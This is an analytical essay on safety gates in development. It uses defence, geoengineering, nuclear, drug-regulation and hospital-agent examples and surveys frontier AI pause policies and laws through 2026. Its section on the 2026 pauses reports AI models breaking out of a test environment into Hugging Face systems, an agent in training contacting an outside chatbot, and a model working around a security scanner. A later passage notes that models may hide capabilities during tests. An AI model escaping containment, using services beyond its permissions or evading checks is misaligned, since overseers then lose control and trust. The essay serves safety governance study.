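The US Department of Defense has three main gates for weapons programmes. A programme passes Milestone A before it matures its technology, Milestone B before it develops the full product, and Milestone C before production. The evidence at these gates includes the technology's readiness level, measured on a scale that NASA began in the 1970s. The scale now runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the technology has worked in real operations. A prototype reaches level 6 by working in a realistic environment and level 7 by working in an operational one.

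The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed gate decisions for decades. It recommends that technologies reach technology readiness level 7 before full development starts. In a 2006 review of 52 weapon programmes, it found that only a small minority had begun development with all their critical technologies mature. Development costs had grown by an average of about 5 per cent in programmes that started with mature technologies and about 35 per cent in the others. The more ambitious programmes probably had less mature technologies and might have overrun anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the gate alone, and it concerns cost rather than safety.

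The F-35 fighter is the most expensive example. In October 2001 GAO advised the Defense Department to wait until the aircraft's critical technologies were mature, but the department started full development that month. It expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft. By 2012 the estimate was about $396 billion for 2,457, roughly double the original cost per aircraft. GAO partly blamed a later decision to buy aircraft while testing was still revealing faults.

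### Readiness levels for machine learning

Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the technology readiness scale to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Their levels run from 0, for research on first principles, to 9, for a deployed system, and each ends in a review. The project team keeps a short "card" that records what the model is for, its data, its known faults and the remaining work. Because machine-learning teams often discover late that their data are wrong, the scheme includes "switchbacks", which return a project to an earlier level without treating this as a failure.

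This would suit the hospital, whose agent should drop back several levels when the supplier replaces the model. The hospital would also have to assign the level to a specific use of the model, because a model at level 9 in a bank's customer service department might be at level 4 on a ward.

A readiness level measures maturity, though, and a mature system can still be dangerous. This matters most for frontier models, because the same training may make them both more useful and more hazardous. A developer that required only readiness would check that a model works well enough to release, but it also needs to check whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

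### The SPICE balloon

The British research project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) had a gate with much broader criteria. It studied whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. Most of the work was modelling and laboratory research, but the engineers also planned a field trial for autumn 2011. A balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would send a little water through it. A working system would need a hose about twenty times as long.

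The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the project's public funders, would allow the trial only if it passed a gate with five criteria:

1. The trial was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks.
2. It complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
4. The team had described the possible future uses and their effects, and had a way to review them as knowledge changed.
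5. The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought of those uses.

In June 2011 an independent panel chaired by Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist, judged that the team had met the first two criteria but had more to do on the other three. The funders postponed the trial that September, while campaign groups were calling for its cancellation. The researchers began the extra work, but in May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the trial off. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that people connected with the project had filed for similar technology. Many of the team hadn't known about the application. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

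An ordinary safety review would have approved the trial, since its main physical risks were a falling balloon and some spilled water. The panel withheld approval because its criteria also covered what the trial was a step towards. However, none of the five criteria covered who stood to profit, and the patent did more to end the trial than the panel did. The case shows that a gate can delay a project that already has money, staff and a set date. It is not evidence that the panel was right, because nobody can say whether the trial would have done any harm.

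The hospital faces a similar question when it runs its agent in the background, where the agent's orders have no effect. The trial is harmless, but if managers already intend to let the agent place real orders if the trial goes well, they should have to say so at the gate.

### Four gates for a frontier model

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that AI developers set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching protections were missing. A frontier model needs at least four gates because the evidence changes so much during development.

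| Gate | Evidence that can exist by then | What the developer still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tests of smaller models, forecasts, attacks on the empty sandbox | What the new model will be able to do |
| At set points during training | Tests of checkpoints, alerts from monitoring | What further training will add |
| Before staff use | Tests of the nearly finished model in containment | How it behaves with real code, messages and internet access |
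| Before release | Records of staff use, outside tests | What a very large number of users will try |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different gates for different levels of capability. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its products and revenue, accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

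OpenAI also puts gates between the three stages it described in November 2026: research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside the research sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, the company runs more tests, reviews the alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

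The gate before internal use is important because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk. Anthropic has a review at the same point, which it shortened for Model 2.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies rules that took effect in August 2025, lets developers decide where to place the earlier gates. Companies that sign its safety chapter run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves by time, computing power, stage of development or level of access. They must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. For their most capable models, they generally have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.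 Leaving the trigger points to developers is reasonable because companies train models so differently, but it also allows a developer to space them far apart for its own convenience.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, illustrates how the criteria work in practice. OpenAI sets performance levels for its pre-release tests in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, while a high one leads to more expensive work, such as red-teaming by experts. The preset levels determine how closely OpenAI looks, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions could make that reasoning fail. An outsider could use those conditions to tell when a gate ought to reopen.

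### Cheap checks for smaller developers

A small company can't afford months of expert testing, and would learn little from much of it if its model were far behind the frontier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, begins with public question sets that are cheap to run. A developer treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it scores below set limits on both general ability and subjects such as laboratory protocols and hacking, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, more expensive measures apply.

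METR leaves the limits blank but lists reference scores. On one set of questions about biology protocols, for example, human experts scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 57.4 per cent. The developer also forecasts how much computing power it would take to cross each limit, so that it can prepare for the full tests in advance.

Under the expensive measures, the developer must run a full evaluation whenever a model uses at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. Before scaling up further, the developer must write a safety case for the next increase and have an outside organisation approve it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must stop frontier development until it can.

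The template's general limits are below the level of the best models of early 2024. Many small developers now probably exceed them with their first serious model, so they may never be in the stage that requires little work. The limits for particular dangers are less outdated, because the skill someone needs to misuse a pathogen hasn't changed.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies closed several gates in 2026, including some they had not described beforehand. The clearest case began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model still in development, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with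 Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

This was close to a textbook example of a gate, because OpenAI had defined the threshold earlier and counted uncertainty against the model instead of waiting for proof. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart it. Without that threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether a later restart was due to sufficient evidence or to impatience.

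The same document set a rule that staff should pause the work if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The rule resembles a small gate inside a training run, and it rightly makes pausing the default. It is also expensive, since monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity OpenAI monitors.

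In the next incident, on 20 September, an agent in training used a badly configured address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the August rule, that was far too slow. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, or if the control itself fails.

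A model can also go back through a gate. OpenAI withdrew one model from internal use after it worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company built new tests from the incidents. Without them, the model could have passed the same gate again.

Anthropic's decisions in November were more precautionary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that more than 100 technical staff would move to projects including alignment. The pause did not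 affect models already on sale.

A gate before pretraining is valuable because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This is the only public criterion, however, and Anthropic hasn't published what results would leave it dissatisfied.

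### Compute, capability or a date

Each gate needs a trigger that shows when a model has reached it. Compute is the easiest trigger to use because a developer knows before training starts how much it plans to use. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with an eighth of the EU's threshold compute could match one trained at the threshold two years earlier.

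METR's use of effective compute largely corrects for this, but a trigger based on a multiple can still miss some models. Suppose a developer evaluates a model with 1 unit of effective compute and then trains others with 3, 9 and 27. The 9-unit model is the first to reach the fourfold trigger, so it is evaluated next. The 27-unit model is the most capable, but it doesn't trigger an evaluation because it has only three times the effective compute of the 9-unit model. The six-month rule is meant to catch such cases.

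In principle, measured capability is the better trigger because it is closer to what people fear. But a developer can learn that a model is able to break into protected systems only after building it, and a model that detects the test or refuses the task may appear to be below the threshold. OpenAI's policy of acting when it can't rule out a capability addresses part of this problem.

A gate set by date requires no technical judgment, and everyone can see whether a company has kept to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei also proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90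 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waits of 14 and 60 days in an existing forecasting model of AI progress, where they delayed superintelligence by 37 and 126 days respectively. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

Those figures depend on one speculative model. A simpler problem is that a waiting period allows time for tests but has no rule for which results would extend it. On the fifteenth day, the developer may proceed regardless of what it has learned, unless a separate gate stops it.

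### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November OpenAI suggested a trigger that all frontier developers could share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged rivals to adopt perplexity as a common measure, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. If *L* is the model's average loss for each word or part of a word, using natural logarithms, then

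perplexity = *e*ᴸ.

In the earlier forecasting example, a loss of 2.36 gives a perplexity of 10.6, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10.6 equally likely continuations. The forecast loss of 2.13 for a model with a hundred times the compute gives a perplexity of 8.4.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

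Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because a developer can calculate it with little compute at every checkpoint and forecast it from small models, and it has no top score for models to reach. But companies would have to measure it on the same secret text and adjust for the different ways their models divide words. It also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model dangerous, because better tools, longer working time or a team of a thousand agents can add abilities without changing how well the underlying model predicts text.

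Differences in perplexity also shrink near the top of the scale. In the same invented example, no amount of compute could bring perplexity below 7.4. A further hundredfold increase in compute would lower it only from 8.4 to 7.7, so a small disagreement about where to set the limit could make a very large difference to which models are allowed.

A more basic objection is that nobody could fail the gate as it stands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the proposal is an opening offer to competitors,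 who would have to negotiate the details. Still, it includes a decision and a general kind of evidence, but no criteria, decision-maker or consequences. Until developers agree on those, perplexity would be more useful for scheduling tests than for judging whether a model may proceed.

### Three gates for the hospital

Because the hospital knows what its agent is for, it can put a gate wherever the agent gains a new way to harm patients, without needing a universal measure.

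| | Gate 1: live records | Gate 2: real patients | Gate 3: no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | May the agent read real records and write drafts that nobody uses? | May clinicians on two adult wards approve its drafts? | May it place orders itself for a fixed list of drugs? |
| Pass criteria | Testers try every tool and can't place an order, change a record or reach the internet. Every known hazard has an owner. | The pharmacy's system rejects all 500 unsigned test orders. Clinicians miss at most 29 of 400 planted errors late in long shifts. Pharmacists find no dangerous error in 2,200 background drafts. Staff get urgent orders through on time for a day with the agent off. | Pharmacists find no dangerous error in 22,000 drafts for the listed drugs. None of 500 altered letters produces an opioid order that the record doesn't support. Night staff can stop the agent and find all its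 active orders within five minutes. Records show that waiting for approval harms patients. |
| Who decides | Head of information security | Chief pharmacist | Chief pharmacist and medical director; either can refuse |
| If evidence is missing | The agent keeps to invented records | The agent stays in the background | Clinicians keep approving every order |

The last criterion for Gate 3 is there for the same reason as SPICE's questions about purpose. If approval isn't delaying anything important, the hospital has no reason to accept the extra risk, however accurate the agent is.

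The limit of 29 misses in 400 planted errors is stricter than one in ten because clinicians could meet a looser limit by luck. Clinicians who catch nine errors in ten would miss 40 on average and have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing 29 or fewer. Those who catch 95 in 100 would pass about 98 per cent of the time. With only 100 planted errors, the hospital could allow just four misses for similar protection, and clinicians who catch 95 in 100 would fail more often than not. The larger trial takes 333 hours if one draft in fifty contains a planted error and each draft takes a minute to review. The hospital should spread the work over many clinicians, since the calculation assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely.

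A pass applies only to the agent that was tested. If the supplier changes the model, the agent goes back to working in the background until it passes Gate 2 again.

### When gates stop working

Cooper later complained that many companies had ineffective gates. In a 2008 article, Cooper quoted a manager who compared projects to express trains, which slow down at stations but never stop before the end of the line.

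Criteria that change after the results arrive are an early sign that a gate isn't working. Suppose the hospital's clinicians miss 34 of the 400 planted errors. Someone will point out that they caught 91.5 per cent, which is better than nine in ten, and suggest relaxing the limit. But the hospital set the limit at 29 misses because clinicians who catch only nine in ten errors could easily score 91.5 per cent by luck. The hospital can change the limit for a future trial if it has a good reason, but this trial still failed.

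Competition can have a similar effect. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk didn't increase. OpenAI announced this policy in advance, which is better than editing the criteria afterwards, but under it the least careful company can influence when another company's gate opens.

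Conditional passes are harder to spot because each one seems reasonable. After finding serious damage to the seals on a space shuttle's booster rockets in 1985, NASA formally barred launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. Managers then waived the restriction for every flight, up to and including the one in January 1986 when a seal failure destroyed *Challenger* and killed seven people. A hospital that lets its agent through Gate 2 "subject to" a repeat of the night-shift trial should make a named person responsible for meeting that condition and set a deadline. If the trial hasn't been repeated by then, the agent automatically returns to the background.

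A gate that no project ever fails is also suspicious. If each review had a one in ten chance of finding a serious shortfall, thirty passes in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. The explanation may be innocent, because teams that respect a gate may wait until they are ready, but then the records should show postponed reviews. The hospital could also test its reviewers, as it tests its clinicians, by including a file with a missing trial and seeing whether anyone refuses to sign.

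## Making early findings bind later development

In the hospital's mock-up, clinicians rejected twelve urgent drafts, and three of the patients still had no replacement order an hour later. Suppose a year has passed, ward staff are waiting for the agent, and fixing the rejection step would take two more weeks. An engineer points out that the finding is based on twelve rejections, on a screen nobody uses any more. The engineer may be right, but managers with a deadline would welcome this argument even if it were wrong.

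A finding can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose the fix costs £20,000 and a year of lost orders would cost £2 million in harm and compensation. The fix is then worthwhile if the finding has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the hospital waits until its wards have organised their work around the old screen, the fix might cost £500,000, and the chance would have to exceed 25 per cent. These figures are assumed, but they show why it makes sense to enforce a weak finding early and demand more evidence for it later.

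### Five degrees of force

A project can give a finding more or less force, depending on who has to respond to it.

| Form | What it requires | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Note in a report | Nothing | Nobody reads the report again |
| Hazard-log entry with an owner | A named person must keep it up to date | The owner closes it to shorten the list |
| Traced requirement | The design must meet it, and a test must check it | People forget the reason and reword it |
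| Condition on a later decision | The decision can't go ahead until someone meets it | The decision-maker waives it |
| Commitment held by an outside body | Any change needs that body's consent | The outsider is slow or poorly informed |

A hazard log is a running record of each hazard, its owner, its controls and whether it is closed. The owner should be able to change whatever causes the hazard. For example, the chief pharmacist would be a better owner for the rejection screen than a junior analyst, because the pharmacist can refuse to use the screen while the analyst can only send monthly reminders about it.

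Traceability means recording the links from a loss to a hazard, a safety constraint, a requirement, a part of the design and a test. For the lost rejections, the links run from a patient's death, through a missing order, to the two-button choice on the screen and the trial that checks it. An engineer who wants to remove the buttons can follow the links back to find out why they exist. If the time limit for urgent medicines changes, the hospital can follow the links forward to find every screen and test that depends on it.

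Keeping these links takes work, and if a project puts every finding through the full procedure, people will soon stop reading its log. The hospital could attach conditions to decisions only for findings that involve a possible death or something it can't undo, and just log the rest.

### Accepting what remains

Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after the hospital has done everything it intends to do, and a named person must accept it. US Defense Department rules require a more senior person to accept a larger risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a top acquisition official can accept a high one, and only after representatives of the system's users agree.

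For the hospital, a useful acceptance might read: "The medical director accepts that up to 1 in 100 rejected urgent drafts may go without a replacement for an hour, on two adult wards, under the approval design, until 1 June." It gives a limit, a place, a design and an end date, so anyone can tell when it no longer applies. The log should mark this as "accepted", not "closed", because the hazard can still harm someone.

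A signature isn't evidence, though. The Nimrod Review found that officials had signed off the aircraft's outstanding risks on an inadequate basis.

### Reactors assessed before they have a site

Britain's nuclear regulators can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen where to build it. In Generic Design Assessment, the designer submits a safety case in stages. The Office for Nuclear Regulation will not accept the design until the designer has settled the most serious concerns. Concerns that depend on evidence that does not exist yet, such as the details of a site or of equipment nobody has bought, become "assessment findings". These pass to whichever company eventually gets a licence to build the reactor.

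Regulatory review can change an architecture before construction begins. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators objected that the computers controlling the EPR, a French reactor design, were too closely linked to the computers meant to protect it. The designers agreed to add a simpler backup that used no computers to the British version before construction began at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

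The licensee may still depart from the accepted design, but it must grade each modification by its importance to safety, and the regulator can insist on approving the most important ones before work proceeds. The assessment findings still apply after the change of company. This is probably the feature most worth copying, because in AI projects, too, the people who made a finding have often left by the time it matters.

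The process is expensive. EDF, which is building Hinkley Point C, has said that British rules required 7,000 design changes, which added 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. EDF had reason to blame the rules because it was explaining a large overrun, but rules of this kind clearly add cost.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies a reactor design by writing it into federal regulations. Tier 1 of the design contains the main features and the tests that the finished plant must pass, and a builder needs a formal exemption to change it. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail. A builder can change most of it without approval after checking the change against written criteria. For example, the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or create the possibility of a new type of accident. Tier 2 details marked with an asterisk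 still need approval. Certification also restricts the regulator, which can impose changes on a certified design only for specified reasons, such as adequate protection of the public.

The tiers work only if they contain the right things. In 2012 inspectors found that steel bars in the foundation of a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia didn't match the certified design. The owner had to ask the regulator to accept the bars, and workers didn't pour the foundation until March 2013, after the regulator had agreed.

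### Medical rules for planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a binding agreement with a drug company about a trial before anyone knows the result. In a special protocol assessment, the company submits its plan for a major trial, and they agree in writing on matters such as its size and what it will measure. Once the trial has begun, they can change the agreement only if both consent in writing, or if the FDA identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.

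The FDA used that exception against Amarin, the maker of a fish-oil drug called Vascepa. The two had agreed that a trial would measure whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The drug did lower them, but trials of other drugs had meanwhile shown that lowering triglycerides in such patients didn't necessarily prevent heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. Amarin appealed and lost. In 2018 a much larger trial found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by a quarter, and the FDA approved it for that purpose the next year. The delay may have kept a useful drug from some patients. Still, the FDA had a sound reason to reopen the agreement, because the new evidence cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides would help these patients.

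For AI in medical devices, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what counts as passing, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as they pass the tests. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

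The hospital could write a plan like this for adding drugs to the agent's list. The plan might allow a new drug once pharmacists had checked a set number of the agent's drafts for that drug and found no dangerous errors. The plan would not cover giving the agent a new tool, so that change would send the agent back to the relevant gate.

### If-then commitments in AI

AI companies bind their later decisions through if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work continues. These commitments suit models that haven't been trained yet, because the developer doesn't have to predict when the ability will appear.

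METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six included both. All twelve explained how the company would update the policy, so a commitment to halt binds a company only as far as the rules for changing the policy allow.

Anthropic's policy has the longest record. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment, made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company had already changed several rules that it found hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days after its three-month deadline. The revised policy extended the interval to six months. The company had also failed to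 design some tests to show a required safety margin, and it dropped the fixed margin from the policy.

Anthropic said it made the two changes because rushed tests were worse and because nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. These are reasonable points, and admitting the failures was better than hiding them. But in both cases, when its practice conflicted with its rule, the company relaxed the rule.

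In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it first applied the standard to a new model. The company argued that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft would add little to it. That may be correct, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because of this argument or because it would soon have to meet the standard.

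### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the central commitment of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

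The policy replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that would be easy to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

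These conditions address the worry about stopping alone, but they may rarely apply, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they are met. They don't require Anthropic to stop in the most dangerous case, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Any company can also use the collective action argument, and none will stop if they all use it.

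The thresholds changed too. The 2025 policy had one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote in its log that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The new threshold requires either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady overall, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It argued that a steady trend is a reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate rather than accelerate.

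That argument is somewhat persuasive for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. But a threshold that covers only runaway progress gives less warning, and Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

The policy also gained some safeguards. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss where its practice departed from the previous one. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies already pose, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy itself, but doesn't need its approval. Anthropic has several internal checks on a change, but no outside body can refuse one.

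*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right, because a false promise misleads the people who rely on it, and withdrawing a promise makes similar promises by others less believable.

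### OpenAI's clause and the critics

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in advance an exception for when a rival is less careful. To use it, the company must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

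This resembles the FDA's exception for a new scientific issue, except that OpenAI decides for itself whether its exception applies, whereas a drug company must leave that decision to the FDA. The announcement at least lets outsiders object, though perhaps only after OpenAI has decided.

Critics disagree about what the companies should do instead. Häggström thinks that a developer on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do. This directly addresses the collective action argument, but it depends on how likely one thinks disaster is, and on whether a company that stopped would persuade others or just lose its influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's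 point would stand even if Amodei were sincere, because a company under commercial pressure is poorly placed to keep a promise to resist it.

### Duties to publish and duties to stop

Laws can hold companies to their promises, but most of the new duties concern publishing. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that under the law, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. Part of the aim is to gather evidence for later laws, because regulating too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

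The duty to comply matters most here, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company also writes the framework, and it has 30 days after making a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could therefore relax a rule that was about to stop it and explain the change afterwards.

California may not be able to enforce an ambitious promise in a company's best-known policy, because the law may cover a different document. OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond legal requirements in places. Anthropic also handles SB 53 through separate compliance documents.

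The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so there is always another threshold ahead. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them.

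Britain has a respected testing institute, AISI, but no equivalent law. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including no power to restrict or halt deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, and insufficient controls on training and internal use. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI's assessment differs from a company's. AISI could find a serious danger before release and have no power to make the developer respond. The committee can only recommend that the government make changes.

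Several proposals have competed in the US Congress. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Restrepo wrote that another House bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

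Federal preemption could make early findings more or less binding. Little would be lost if a federal law that required developers to stop replaced a state law that only required them to publish. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without imposing an equivalent duty, companies would no longer have to comply with their own frameworks. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption, limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers.

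In November, Amodei proposed much stronger duties, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Developers would assess the risk whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, and government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would also block models whose safety had not kept up. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, but considers the standards Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps in the same direction, including the November pauses, but Amodei calls these experiments, not permanent commitments.

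| Rules | Duty to publish | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Safety framework, and reasons for changing it | Only where the company's own framework requires it |
| EU, in force | Reports to regulators and some public summaries | Companies that sign the Code may not release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| Britain | None specific to frontier AI | None specific to frontier AI |
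| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Government or licensed testers could block release and training |

A duty to publish still has some effect, because customers, journalists and employees can compare a company's conduct with its promises, and a change of policy becomes news. But publication works by embarrassing companies, which takes time and may not bother all of them. It helps least with a risk that could become irreversible during training, before the public knows the model exists.

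### Which part to bind

One way to allow for mistakes in early findings is to make the safety constraint binding but not the means of meeting it. The hospital would require every patient who urgently needs a medicine to have an active order within a set time, but it wouldn't require two buttons. Engineers could replace the buttons with something better without asking for an exemption, so the hospital would avoid the kind of problem Vogtle had with its steel bars.

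Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models, which it had found overly rigid, and instead asked for strong arguments that the risk was contained. It recognized that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. A company that judges its own argument can accept a weak one. Any constraint based on early findings therefore needs a test, and someone outside the team should judge the result.

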